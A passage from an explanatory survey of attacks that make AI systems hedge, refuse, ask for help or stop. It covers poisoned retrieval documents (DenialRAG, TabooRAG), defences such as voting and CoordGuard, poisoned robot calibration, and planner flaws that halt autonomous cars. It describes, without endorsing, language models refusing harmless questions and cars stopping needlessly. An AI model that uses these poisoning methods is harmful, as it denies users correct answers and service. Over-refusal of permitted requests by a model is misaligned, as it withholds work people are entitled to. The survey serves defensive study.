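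A planted document can also describe a disagreement and then settle it. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested short documents that name the correct answer, call it a common misconception, explain how the supposed mistake arose and assert a false answer. Earlier attacks had usually avoided the correct answer because mentioning it might help the model recall it. The attacker could add one document of at most 100 words, but could not query the system or access it in any other way.

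On 100 questions from each of three datasets, the false answer appeared in 86 to 94 percent of Mistral 7B's replies, 62 to 77 percent of GPT-5.2's and 31 to 44 percent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable to an older attack that presents the correct answer as out of date, which succeeded on 69 to 91 percent of questions. The average success rate over four models and three datasets fell by 17 percentage points when the researchers removed the denial and left only the false claim.

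In military terms, this is an M-type deception, which misleads, whereas DEJA's documents increase ambiguity. In both cases, the document describes a conflict. The model hedges when the document leaves the conflict open and tends to give the false answer when the document resolves it. However, the results don't clearly separate these two outcomes, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, so a reply that listed both answers without choosing would also have counted.

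### Errors that nobody planted

Document collections also contain mistakes and contradictions without any adversary. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) imitated these flaws by having a language model rewrite reference documents for a multiple-choice exam. Some rewritten documents stated a wrong answer as fact, some contradicted the correct answer, and others contained mistyped numbers or irrelevant filler. Five systems each answered 700 questions with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ranges covering three levels of severity.

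| Model | No documents | Clean | Wrong answer as fact | Contradiction | Everything mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 73–76 | 88–90 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 99 | 51–53 | 41–56 | 82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 100 | 50–51 | 60–68 | 91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 100 | 29–31 | 36–46 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 99 | 25–28 | 23–38 | 75 |

All five systems performed similarly with clean documents but differed more with false ones. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but was far more easily misled by false ones. Filler and mistyped numbers reduced accuracy much less than false documents did. In the mixed condition, about 79 percent of the retrieved texts came from altered documents, yet even the weakest system answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly. Some accurate evidence was usually still available, and many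 of the alterations were harmless.

Moderate contradictions lowered the scores of four of the five systems more than obvious ones did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41 percent with moderate contradictions and 56 percent with either subtle or obvious ones. This roughly fits the idea that a false report must be plausible to work, but a language model assigned the severity levels and nobody checked them against human judgment.

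The systems had to pick an option and could not abstain, so the test measures which source a model follows, not how easily it freezes. Yang and colleagues also state that the benchmark is not meant for agents that carry out tasks.

### Is there a credal set behind the hedging?

An agent with a credal set hedges because an action that looks good under one of its models looks bad under another. A language model's reply can look the same, but the model may hedge simply because hedged text is a likely continuation of its input. It computes a single probability distribution over the next piece of text, and a document about contradictory archives makes another sentence about them likely.

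The jamming results fit the simpler explanation better. A near-gibberish string that offers no alternative account should not give a system more hypotheses to consider, yet it made systems say they did not know the answer. Evidence that gave real grounds for doubt should also affect many models, but the string failed on most other models. DEJA's documents did affect many models. Those models may have responded to the content, or they may share a tendency to write cautiously about disputed topics, which is Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

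A better test would look at choices as well as wording. After the system read the planted document, testers could ask it to name one lake, or to decide whether to accept bets on Bass Lake at various odds. If it still named Bass Lake and accepted the same bets as before, the document would have changed only its wording. If it declined bets both for and against Bass Lake over a consistent range of odds, it would be behaving as if it had a range of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues scored the usefulness of the replies, and those scores can't distinguish these cases.

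A designer should care about the difference, even if an attacker who wants a useless reply may not. Tests for admitting or dropping a model assume that the agent keeps its models separate. When five documents share one prompt, the language model combines them in a way the designer can't inspect, and there is no separate model to reject.

### Answering from each document separately

A designer can restore the separation by having the language model produce a separate answer from each document, or each small group of documents, and then combining the answers. This resembles the committee that philosophers use to explain credal sets. RobustRAG, a method by Chong Xiang and colleagues, combines the answers by voting. The table shows how often DenialRAG's false answer appeared on Natural Questions under this and four other defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested.

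| Defence | Mistral 7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 69% |
| Reword the question | 78% | 64% | 55% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 86% | 18% | 19% |
| Filter out documents that conflict with the rest or with the model's knowledge | 53% | 41% | 36% |
| Have the model reconcile documents with its own knowledge | 77% | 68% | 8% |
| Answer separately and vote | 17% | 12% | 15% |

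Voting was the only defence that worked well on all three models, though on HotpotQA the false answer still appeared in 26 to 37 percent of their replies. Defences that rely on the model's own judgment or knowledge varied much more. The measure does not detect freezing, because a system that refused every question would never give the false answer and so would score as perfectly defended.

The voting rule determines how easily planted doubt can stop the system. Suppose the retriever returns five documents, each honest document has an 80 percent chance of leading to the correct answer, and the system replies only if a minimum number of answers match. An adversary replaces some of the documents with ones that lead to no answer. The table gives the chance that the system still replies correctly, assuming that errors from the honest documents are independent and never produce matching wrong answers.

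| Planted documents | Three matching answers needed | Five matching answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 33% |
| 1 | 82% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

One planted document always stops the system if all five must agree, as one spurious model can stop an agent that follows the unanimity rule, but it does the user relatively little harm if three are enough. Voting might therefore weaken DEJA, which plants a single document, but Zhang and colleagues did not include voting among their defences.

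### When the planted documents agree

Voting protects a system only while planted documents are a small minority of those retrieved. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) gave the attacker three passages per question, worded differently but supporting the same false answer. They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and Qwen2.5-7B as the main model. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94 percent of cases, and all three did in 53 percent, which gave the attacker a majority. This setup favored the attacker, because the researchers put the passages straight onto the retriever's shortlist. When the retriever had to find them in the full collection, the shares fell to 77 and 20 percent.

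The attack beat two voting-type defences 23 percent of the time when one of the top five passages was planted, 52 percent when two were, and 59 percent when three were. Two planted passages can outvote the other three because those three may each give a different answer or none.

Li and colleagues propose looking for the agreement itself. Their detector, CoordGuard, gives each pair of passages a weight

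$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between passages $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ is the similarity of passage $i$ to the question. A pair gets a high weight only if the passages resemble each other and both are relevant. The detector links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that question, scores the resulting groups and removes the top one before the model reads anything. It can do this every time it finds a group, or only when the score is higher than is usual for honest passages.

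| Defence | False answer when attacked | Correct when nothing is planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 33% |
| Voting | 51% | 22% |
| Always remove the group | 17% | 19% |
| Remove it only if the score is unusually high | 33% | 32% |

The strictest setting lets through less than half as many attacks as voting does, but it loses over 40 percent of the answers the system would otherwise get right. Genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other, so the detector removed at least one passage on about 90 percent of the questions that had no planted passages. In four fifths of the cases where this made an answer worse, the detector had removed the only passages supporting the correct answer.

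Removing the planted passages usually doesn't restore the correct answer either. On questions where the attack had succeeded, the filtered system gave the correct answer 21 percent of the time, the planted answer 12 percent and some other answer 61 percent. Replacing the removed passages with other relevant ones raised the correct share to 40 percent, in a test where the replacements were known not to be planted.

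In most of these experiments, the attacker wants one particular false answer. In one variant, the three planted passages each gave a different false answer, which is closer to spreading doubt. The detector still found a group in 94 percent of cases, because all three passages were about the subject of the question. A single planted passage is harder to catch because there is no other planted passage to group it with. In a controlled comparison, the strict setting let through 21 percent of attacks with one planted passage but only 7 or 8 percent of those with two or three.

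Voting and group detection therefore have opposite weaknesses, and an attacker who doesn't know which one a system uses can't be sure how many documents to plant. Neither method tests whether a passage is true. Li and colleagues recommend combining their method with checks on where each passage came from and what it claims, which would let a system keep several honest passages that agree.

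## Triggering refusals, requests for help and hand-offs

Most of the planted documents described so far left a language model unsure which answer was right. A planted document can also leave the answer clear but make answering look dangerous. A cautious system may decline in either case.

The reason a system declines determines what would make it answer again. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, a wrong one −10 and declining 0. If a planted document lowers the system's worst-case chance of being right to 40 percent, answering is worth −2 at worst, so a maxmin system declines. An honest document that raised that chance to 80 percent would make answering worth 6 at worst, and the system would answer. But if the planted document suggests that giving the answer would do 50 points of harm, the worst case is −40 even when the system is certain of the answer, so more evidence about the answer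 would not change its decision.

### Making a harmless question look dangerous

Over-refusal is when a language model refuses a harmless request because it contains alarming words or topics. Most research on it has used fixed sets of test questions, but adversaries can also cause it deliberately. MutedRAG, a 2025 method by Pan Suo and colleagues, planted documents containing openly harmful requests so that the model's safeguards would block its reply to an innocent question. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this method still stopped 68 to 75 percent of answers from Llama-3 8B, but only 2 to 6 percent from the newer GPT-5.2.

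The TabooRAG attack plants an ordinary-looking document that puts the subject of the question in a sensitive setting. For a question about who somebody is, the document might describe a court order protecting that person's identity. It contains no instruction to refuse. The attacker knew the question and could add one document, but could not query the target system or find out which retriever or model it used. A language model wrote each document and revised it by testing it on a stand-in system. This took nine model calls on average, compared with about 3,900 for a jamming document.

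The researchers took 200 questions from each of three datasets and left out those a system couldn't answer even without an attack. MS-MARCO consists of web searches, some of them medical. GPT-5.2 classified 85 percent of all the questions as unrelated to any sensitive topic. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model stopped answering when attacked with documents built against DeepSeek-V3.2.

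| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 62 | 53 | 61 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 64 | 53 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 46 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63 | 56 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69 | 66 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81 | 65 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 60 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 69 | 95 |

Jamming documents stopped only 20 to 25 percent of GPT-5.2's answers in the same tests, even though the attacker could build them directly against GPT-5.2. On HotpotQA, an older attack that added an explicit order to refuse did better than TabooRAG on eight of the nine models. But a filter for planted instructions caught most of the older attack's documents, and it lowered TabooRAG's average success rate only from 66 to 62 percent.

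The documents also transferred well between models. On Natural Questions, the researchers built a set of documents against each of the nine models and tried it on the other eight. Success rates ranged from 42 to 85 percent. Documents built against Llama-3 8B stopped 83 percent of GPT-5.2's answers, compared with 78 percent of Llama's own. An attacker could therefore prepare the documents using a small, freely available model.

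Li and colleagues think the documents transfer between models because developers train their models to refuse the same kinds of content. They found that models from different developers tended to refuse the same questions under attack. For a random pair of questions, one that a model refused and one that it answered, there was about an 80 percent chance that models from other families refused the first more often. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if some documents were more convincing than others.

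### What an "I don't know" means

The prompts included the usual fallback instruction to say "I don't know", and the attack often produced that reply, which looks like a report of insufficient evidence. To check whether it was, Li and colleagues removed only that instruction in 212 such cases. The model then refused openly in 206 of them. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly been refusing on safety grounds, using the words the prompt supplied.

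That test isn't conclusive by itself. Elsewhere in the paper, a refusal includes any reply indicating that the model can't answer, so some of the 206 might still have been about missing evidence. A second experiment makes that less likely. When the researchers gave the models every document known to contain the answer, TabooRAG still stopped 53 to 78 percent of answers on Natural Questions. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 78 percent, slightly higher than before. The rate for an attack that planted five documents per question fell from 34–51 percent to 4–12 percent, which suggests that it had worked mainly by crowding out the genuine documents.

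The researchers also examined the internal activity of five open models and found a pattern that distinguishes requests a model refuses from those it accepts. TabooRAG's documents shifted the activity towards refusal in all five. With jamming documents, the activity in the more capable models mostly still resembled the response to a harmless request.

A designer who believed the "I don't know" replies might have the system retrieve more documents, but this generally made the attack more successful because the planted document was then more likely to be among them. Having a second model check whether the documents supported each refusal didn't help much either. With GPT-5.2, the attack's success rates stayed at 76, 66 and 94 percent, because the planted document did support the refusal, just as it had supported the hedged answers that citation checking failed to catch. A fake-news classifier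 lowered the rates to 54 and 77 percent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but had almost no effect on MS-MARCO.

A designer could instead have the system judge danger from the user's question alone and use the documents only to find the answer. This would stop a planted court order from making an innocent question look dangerous, but the system would also ignore a genuine court order. Li and colleagues did not test this defence.

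### Asking for help when several options remain

Some systems have an explicit rule for when to stop and ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps and gives each a confidence score. The steps that score above a threshold form the *prediction set*. If the set contains exactly one step, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

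*Conformal prediction* is the statistical method that sets the threshold. The designers collect $N$ scenarios in which they know the right step, and for each they record one minus the model's confidence in that step. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate they will accept. If that value is $\hat q$ and $f(y)$ is the model's confidence in step $y$, the prediction set is

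$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}$$

If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the collected ones, the set contains the right step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds no matter how poor the model's confidence scores are, because poor scores only make the set larger.

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot collect 99 scenarios and accept a failure rate of 10 percent. The 90th smallest value is 0.80, so a step needs a confidence of at least 0.20 to enter the set. The robot then reaches a junction with four options. The table shows its scores without interference, after an attacker puts up an ambiguous notice, and after a more convincing deception.

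| Option | No attack | Ambiguous notice | Convincing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on the footpath | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Take the side street | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Cross the road | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Return to the depot | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Options in the set | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| What the robot does | Continues | Asks for help | Takes the side street |

After the ambiguous notice, the robot still rates the footpath more than three times as likely to be right as the side street, but it asks for help anyway. The attacker only has to keep one wrong option in the set to trigger that request, and shifting 8 points of confidence from the footpath to the side street is enough. Making the robot take the side street without asking requires a shift of more than 60 points.

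A higher threshold doesn't remove the weakness. At 0.60, two options could never both pass, but the notice could lower the footpath's score to 0.55 and leave the set empty, which also makes the robot ask for help. Demanding greater reliability makes the robot easier to stop. If the designers accepted a failure rate of only 5 percent, they would use the 95th smallest value instead of the 90th. If that value were 0.90, the threshold would fall to 0.10, and the robot would ask for help at this junction even without an attack.

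Ren and colleagues studied ordinary ambiguity, such as an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, and did not test an attacker. Even without one, their robots often asked for help. A kitchen robot using KnowNo asked in 67 percent of trials and chose an acceptable plan in 87 percent, compared with 62 percent if it never asked. A robot arm sorting toy food asked at least once in 92 percent of trials. When the researchers gave KnowNo a different language model with less reliable scores, it still met its success target, but the share of trials with a request for help rose to 86 percent.

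### Poisoning the threshold

An adversary who can alter the calibration records can make the robot ask for help more often without interfering at each junction. Suppose the adversary changes five of the 99 records so that the step marked as right is one the model had considered almost impossible. Five small values rise to nearly 1, and the value that ranked 95th now ranks 90th. The threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10, as if the designers had halved the failure rate they accept. Until somebody recalibrates it, the robot then asks for help whenever a wrong option scores between 0.10 and 0.20.

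The adversary can also push the threshold up, which shrinks the sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) analyses such an attack, in which altered calibration records make the sets more likely to exclude the right answer. A robot with such a threshold may act when it should have asked for help.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calls a prediction set *coverage reliable* if an adversary cannot shrink it by removing options, and *size reliable* if an adversary cannot inflate it by adding them. Only size reliability protects the robot from freezing. A designer who cared only about coverage could enlarge every set as a precaution, but the robot would then ask for help more often, even without an attack.

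### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

An attacker can change a system's confidence without changing its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this to image classifiers by making tiny changes to the pixels. They lowered a classifier's confidence on images it labelled correctly and raised it on images it labelled incorrectly. They discarded any change that altered the label, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

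The researchers measured the damage by the error rate among the predictions a user would accept, averaged over cutoffs that ranged from accepting only the most confident predictions to accepting all of them. Image changes of at most half a percent of the brightness range raised this rate from 7 to 44 percent for a classifier called ResNet50 and from 7 to 19 percent for EfficientNet. The classifiers' accuracy stayed at 76 and 78 percent, respectively. The attacker could see only the target's labels and used ten other ResNet50 models as a stand-in, which may be why the attack did the most damage to ResNet50. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet, almost all of the most confident fifth of the model's predictions were wrong.

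They also attacked SelectiveNet, which learns when to reject an image instead of classifying it. In one version, again with full access to the system, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.7 to 8.3 percent. Averaging the confidence of several classifiers gave some protection. When the attacker used stand-in models of the same type, the average error rate rose to 28 percent for a group of five ResNet50 classifiers, compared with 44 percent for one.

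These results show that confidence is easy to manipulate, but they don't measure freezing. Galil and El-Yaniv kept the share of accepted images fixed when they compared error rates, so they counted accepted mistakes, not withheld correct answers. Many deployed systems would use a fixed confidence threshold. If a classifier accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, lowering a correct one from 0.95 to 0.85 makes it abstain. An attacker who only wanted the system to abstain could lower confidence on every image. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack was harder to carry out because it required knowing which labels were correct.

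### Choosing who decides

When a system asks for help, it lets someone else decide. An adversary who can influence who that is can steer the system by triggering the request. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies this in systems that learn to send each case either to their main model or to one of several experts. A component called the *rejector* scores the model and the experts on each case and sends it to whichever has the highest score. Its training penalizes both expected errors and consulting an expert.

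The researchers describe two attacks that make small changes to the input. An untargeted attack sends the case to anyone other than the best choice, while a targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker picked. In their example, the attacker steers cases to an affiliated specialist who charges for each consultation.

Suppose a hospital's system can classify a scan itself or send it to one of two specialists, and a mistake costs 100 points.

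| Who decides | Chance of a mistake | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own model | 12% | 0 | 12 |
| Specialist A | 3% | 5 | 8 |
| Specialist B | 6% | 8 | 14 |

The rejector should choose specialist A. If an attacker alters the scan so that the rejector chooses B, the hospital loses 6 points on average and B earns a fee of 8. The attack would be hard to notice from a single case, because B is usually right and consulting a specialist looks like a cautious decision.

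Montreuil and colleagues report that both kinds of attack worked against the leading methods for training rejectors. Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector against the worst small change to each input, and held up much better in their experiments. SARD protects only the choice of expert, so the chosen expert may still give bad advice.

The decision may also go to another AI model. If a company routed dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model, an adversary could plant an alarming document so that users got worse answers. Neither model would have to refuse, so users might not notice the change.

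### Exhausting the person who answers

Montreuil and colleagues also warn that an attacker can overload an expert with cases. Suppose one operator can answer 30 requests an hour and a fleet of delivery robots normally sends 24. If an attacker triggers another 12 an hour, the backlog grows by 6 an hour, and after five hours a robot that stops waits an hour for an answer. Every robot that asks for help has to wait, including those at real trenches, though the attacker caused only a third of the requests. Robotaxi companies that use remote staff face the same problem.

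The operator could keep up by spending less time on each request, but would probably make more mistakes. KnowNo's guarantee depends on the operator always choosing correctly when the right option is in the set. If the operator chose wrongly one time in ten, the success rate of a robot that asks for help in 67 percent of its tasks could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. If an attack made the robot ask in every task, the rate could fall by up to 10 points.

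Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that people's procedures for checking work developed at the pace of human output and that AI agents can overwhelm those procedures. He treats human supervisors' understanding as a separate target for attack, alongside an agent's evidence and authority. His argument is conceptual, and he does not estimate how quickly supervisors' judgment deteriorates.

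Designers can reduce the load by grouping requests with a common cause. If one sign stops 12 robots, the operator could inspect it once and send all of them the same answer. The attacker would then need 12 different signs to cause the same delay. However, a single wrong answer would send all 12 robots the wrong way.

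## Physical interference that makes autonomous vehicles stop

Like the delivery robot, a driverless car can call remote staff and has a safe state to fall back on. But it travels on public roads, where anyone can change what its sensors detect and a stopped vehicle gets in other people's way.

### What counts as a safe stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the safe state a *minimal-risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". At levels 4 and 5, where nobody on board has to be ready to take over, the automated driving system must be able to reach this state by itself. It does so after a failure that prevents it from driving reliably, or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for,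 such as driving in a mapped city centre.

The standard allows the vehicle to stop in its lane, move out of traffic or return to a depot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British standards vocabulary, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle might stop at once if it had damaged its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed United Nations text explains that international requirements also establish when a vehicle needs a minimal-risk condition, but not how it should reach one.

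Many of the stops that an adversary might want to cause are not minimal-risk conditions in this sense. If a car waits because its software misclassifies a clear lane as blocked, the software is still doing its ordinary driving task. If the car requests guidance from a remote worker, it is using what SAE International calls remote assistance, in which the worker gives advice but the software continues to drive. Minimal-risk conditions, mistaken waits and requests for remote assistance can all leave the car standing in the road, but they have different triggers, so a designer who protects against one may leave the car exposed to the others.

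### From a sensor reading to a stop

An attacker can interfere with an autonomous vehicle at any stage from sensing to path planning. When a car approaches a cardboard box at the roadside, its lidar and cameras record points and pixels, which perception software groups into an object with a size and position. Prediction software then estimates where the object will go. A *behavioural planner* decides whether to continue, change lanes or stop, and other software turns that decision into a path.

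Early studies focused on the sensors. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Yulong Cao and colleagues, showed that laser pulses could make a lidar record points where there was no object. The team tested the attack on Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, and its perception software detected a false obstacle close ahead in about 75 percent of attempts. In simulations, a false obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a waiting car from setting off. A year later, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Ben Nassi and colleagues, showed that commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to some projected images of people and road signs as if they were real.

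Both attacks are mainly ordinary deception, because the software treated a false object as real. A second kind of sensor makes such deception harder, but it can also produce conflicting readings. If the lidar detects an obstacle and the camera detects a clear road, a car that brakes for any reported obstacle will still stop. The attacker has to fool only one of the two sensors, as with the robot that stops at any report of a trench.

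### Harmless objects and fixed margins

An attacker may not need to deceive an autonomous vehicle's sensors to make it stop. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a planner given the exact position of every object would still stop without good reason. They called this a *semantic denial of service*. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable, for example by flooding it with requests. In the semantic version, the driving software runs normally but makes such a cautious decision that the car fails to complete its trip or takes much longer.

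The attacker in the study could add only ordinary objects, in ways that traffic rules allowed, such as boxes beside the road, parked bicycles, pedestrians on the pavement and cars in their own lanes. Putting a box in front of the car did not count as an attack, because the car would be right to stop.

One flaw came from the space that planners leave around obstacles. If two objects stand just outside the lane, one on each side, and the planner adds a buffer of $b$ to each, then a lane of width $w$ has a usable width of

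$$w - 2b$$

The planner treats the lane as blocked if the result is less than the car's width. Apollo used a buffer of 0.4 metres and a default car width of 2.11 metres. Autoware, another open-source system, used a buffer of 1.2 metres. The table applies the formula to a narrow urban lane and a wider one.

| Lane width | Usable width in Apollo | Usable width in Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 1.9 m | 0.3 m |
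| 3.5 m | 2.7 m | 1.1 m |

A car 2.11 metres wide would therefore stop in the narrow lane with either system, and in the wider lane with Autoware, even though nothing is in its lane.

This buffer works like a small ambiguity set. The planner behaves as if each object could be up to 0.4 or 1.2 metres closer than it appears, and it allows for both objects being in their worst positions at once. The attacker places objects where the designer's existing buffer keeps the vehicle from driving on, without enlarging the set.

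Further observation doesn't help a planner that uses a fixed buffer, because the buffer stays the same size. In a full simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes that were clearly off the road. It was still there after about 30 minutes, which was plenty of time to establish that the boxes were stationary. The researchers examined the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved.

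### Searching for wrong stops

Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. To identify wrong stops, they wrote a *planning invariant* for each driving situation, a rule that states what the planner should do as long as the surrounding objects meet certain conditions. For example, a car should keep following its lane if all stationary objects are outside that lane. PlanFuzz then generates objects at random, corrects any that break the conditions, and feeds their exact sizes and positions to the planner.

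Random changes alone are inefficient, because most arrangements of boxes have no visible effect. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the planner's code came to ordering a stop. In simplified form, the measure is

$$D = \sum_{p} w_p\, C_p\, G_p$$

where $p$ runs over the comparisons in the code that can influence the decision. $C_p$ measures how many steps in the program separate that comparison from the command to stop. $G_p$ is the difference between the two numbers being compared, as a share of the largest difference found so far, or 1 if the code hasn't reached the comparison. The weight $w_p$ is 1 for comparisons that directly control the command and smaller for those that only affect the data it uses.

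In a 2.7-metre lane, the usable width exceeds the car's width by 0.59 metres if the whole lane is usable. An object at one edge reduces the usable width in Apollo to 2.3 metres and the difference to 0.19 metres, so $G_p$ falls from 1 to about 0.32. The car hasn't reacted yet, but the drop shows that this arrangement is promising, so the tool varies it further. It keeps the arrangements with the lowest $D$ until the planner stops or the search no longer improves.

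The researchers ran PlanFuzz on two versions of Apollo, 3.0 and 5.0, and on Autoware. They started from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation, which gave them 28,789 planning decisions to vary. They found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | Flaws | Objects that triggered them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | Objects beside the lane, vehicles in other lanes | Permanent stop or sudden braking |
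| Changing lanes or passing an obstruction | 3 | A car behind, a vehicle parked beyond the obstruction, a box off the road | Missed lane change or permanent stop |
| Crossing an intersection | 3 | Standing or departing pedestrians, parked bicycles | Permanent stop or sudden braking |

Measuring closeness made the search faster. On starting scenes known to lead to the nine flaws, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each one, compared with 208 seconds when it chose objects without the measure. A general-purpose testing program found none of them in 24 hours. The researchers' success therefore took more than trying enough boxes, though these times don't show how long it would take to find a flaw in an unfamiliar planner.

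### How much doubt the planners had

Wan and colleagues attribute three of the nine flaws to excessive buffers and five to excessive caution about what pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles might do. The remaining flaw was probably a programming mistake.

Those five are closer to real ambiguity. A person standing by a crossing may be about to step out or may be waiting for a friend. A bicycle near a stop sign may be parked, or it may belong to a cyclist who arrived before the car and should go first. At four-way stops, Apollo kept a list of vehicles and bicycles that had arrived earlier and waited for them to leave. But it allowed up to 5 metres when judging whether a bicycle was in a lane, and even a typical highway lane is only 3.6 metres wide. In simulation, two parked bicycles kept the car waiting indefinitely at an empty intersection.

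An agent with a credal set could start with both models of the bicycle and, after a few minutes without movement, discard the one in which a cyclist is waiting. Apollo had time limits meant to end such waits, but they did not stop the attack. The code compared distances and times with fixed thresholds instead of weighing the two explanations, so the planner acted like an ambiguity-averse agent even though it did not represent ambiguity.

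The evidence is strong for the planners tested. PlanFuzz supplied correct object positions, so faulty sensors can't explain the stops, and the researchers checked every flaw by hand. They also drove a lidar-equipped car past a cardboard box and a trash can beside a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, Autoware produced a stop decision in every frame. A person drove the car for safety, so the test confirmed the decision but did not show a driverless car stopping in traffic.

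The researchers could examine only open-source code, so it is harder to say how many commercial vehicles had similar flaws. They cite a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Its display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but Waymo had published no explanation. The car twice requested help from remote staff, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come.

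All seven Apollo flaws also existed in version 6.0, the latest at the time. The researchers informed 24 companies developing autonomous vehicles, according to a presentation of the work by Wan and colleagues. The presentation doesn't list any replies.

A smaller buffer would remove some of the flaws. In the 2.7-metre lane, a car 2.11 metres wide could pass if the planner required no more than about 0.3 metres on each side. But the existing buffers may be necessary for safety at normal speeds. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the speed, since a slower car needs less room. A car that slowed to a walking pace might then pass the boxes. They leave designing such a margin to future work, because it would also have to account for vehicle size and road conditions.

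Later research has done more to improve the testing of planners than to settle how cautious they should be. Wan (2025), in *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects*, added a tool that traces a discovered fault to its cause and reduces the manual work by more than 98.5 percent. *SafePlanner* (2026), which presents another testing method, points out that a car behind a stationary vehicle may reasonably wait, change lanes, or pull out and return. Standards place few constraints on how software should choose, so much depends on developers' rules of thumb. This also limits planning invariants, which can identify a stop on an empty road as wrong but can't be used to determine clearly whether it is wrong to stop behind a van that might be about to leave.

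### Cones, pranks and crowds

Activists soon began stopping commercial robotaxis with traffic cones, an even simpler tool than roadside boxes. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put cones on the bonnets of driverless cars from Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. A car would then stay stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group was protesting against a planned expansion of robotaxi services, which California's utilities regulator approved that August.

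The protesters deliberately exploited the cars' caution by placing cones on their bonnets, but there is little sign that this worked by creating ambiguity. The cone was really there, and an object on the bonnet seems to have been enough to make a car stop. A cone might also have blocked part of a sensor's view and left the software unsure of the road ahead. Outsiders can't tell from videos of stationary cars which explanation is right. The protesters didn't need to know, since the same trick worked on two companies' vehicles.

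In San Francisco in 2025, software engineer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time as a prank. The cars arrived and waited for passengers who never got in. Waymo responded by stopping pickups nearby until the next morning. Walz called the prank a denial-of-service attack, and it was one in the ordinary sense, because the group used up the service by requesting it. It wasn't a semantic denial of service, because each car responded sensibly to its order and the prank didn't depend on the cars' caution.

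Crowds can also stop a car without making it uncertain. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalized several Waymo cars and set them on fire, and the company suspended service in the area. A car surrounded by people can't drive off without a serious risk of hitting someone, whichever reasonable model of the world is right. The attackers exploit the fact that the car is designed to avoid injuring people, so a more precise estimate of their intentions would not let it drive away.

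In UC Irvine (2022), a university news release on the PlanFuzz research, Qi Alfred Chen notes that vehicles can't distinguish an object left by accident from one planted to stop them. A planner designed to ignore objects only in suspected attacks would therefore need evidence that its sensors don't normally provide. That evidence would be unnecessary if the planner responded correctly to a harmless box, regardless of who had put it there. Intent still matters to the police and to anyone deciding how to prevent a repeat.

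### A power cut with no attacker

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*), although nobody had tampered with them.

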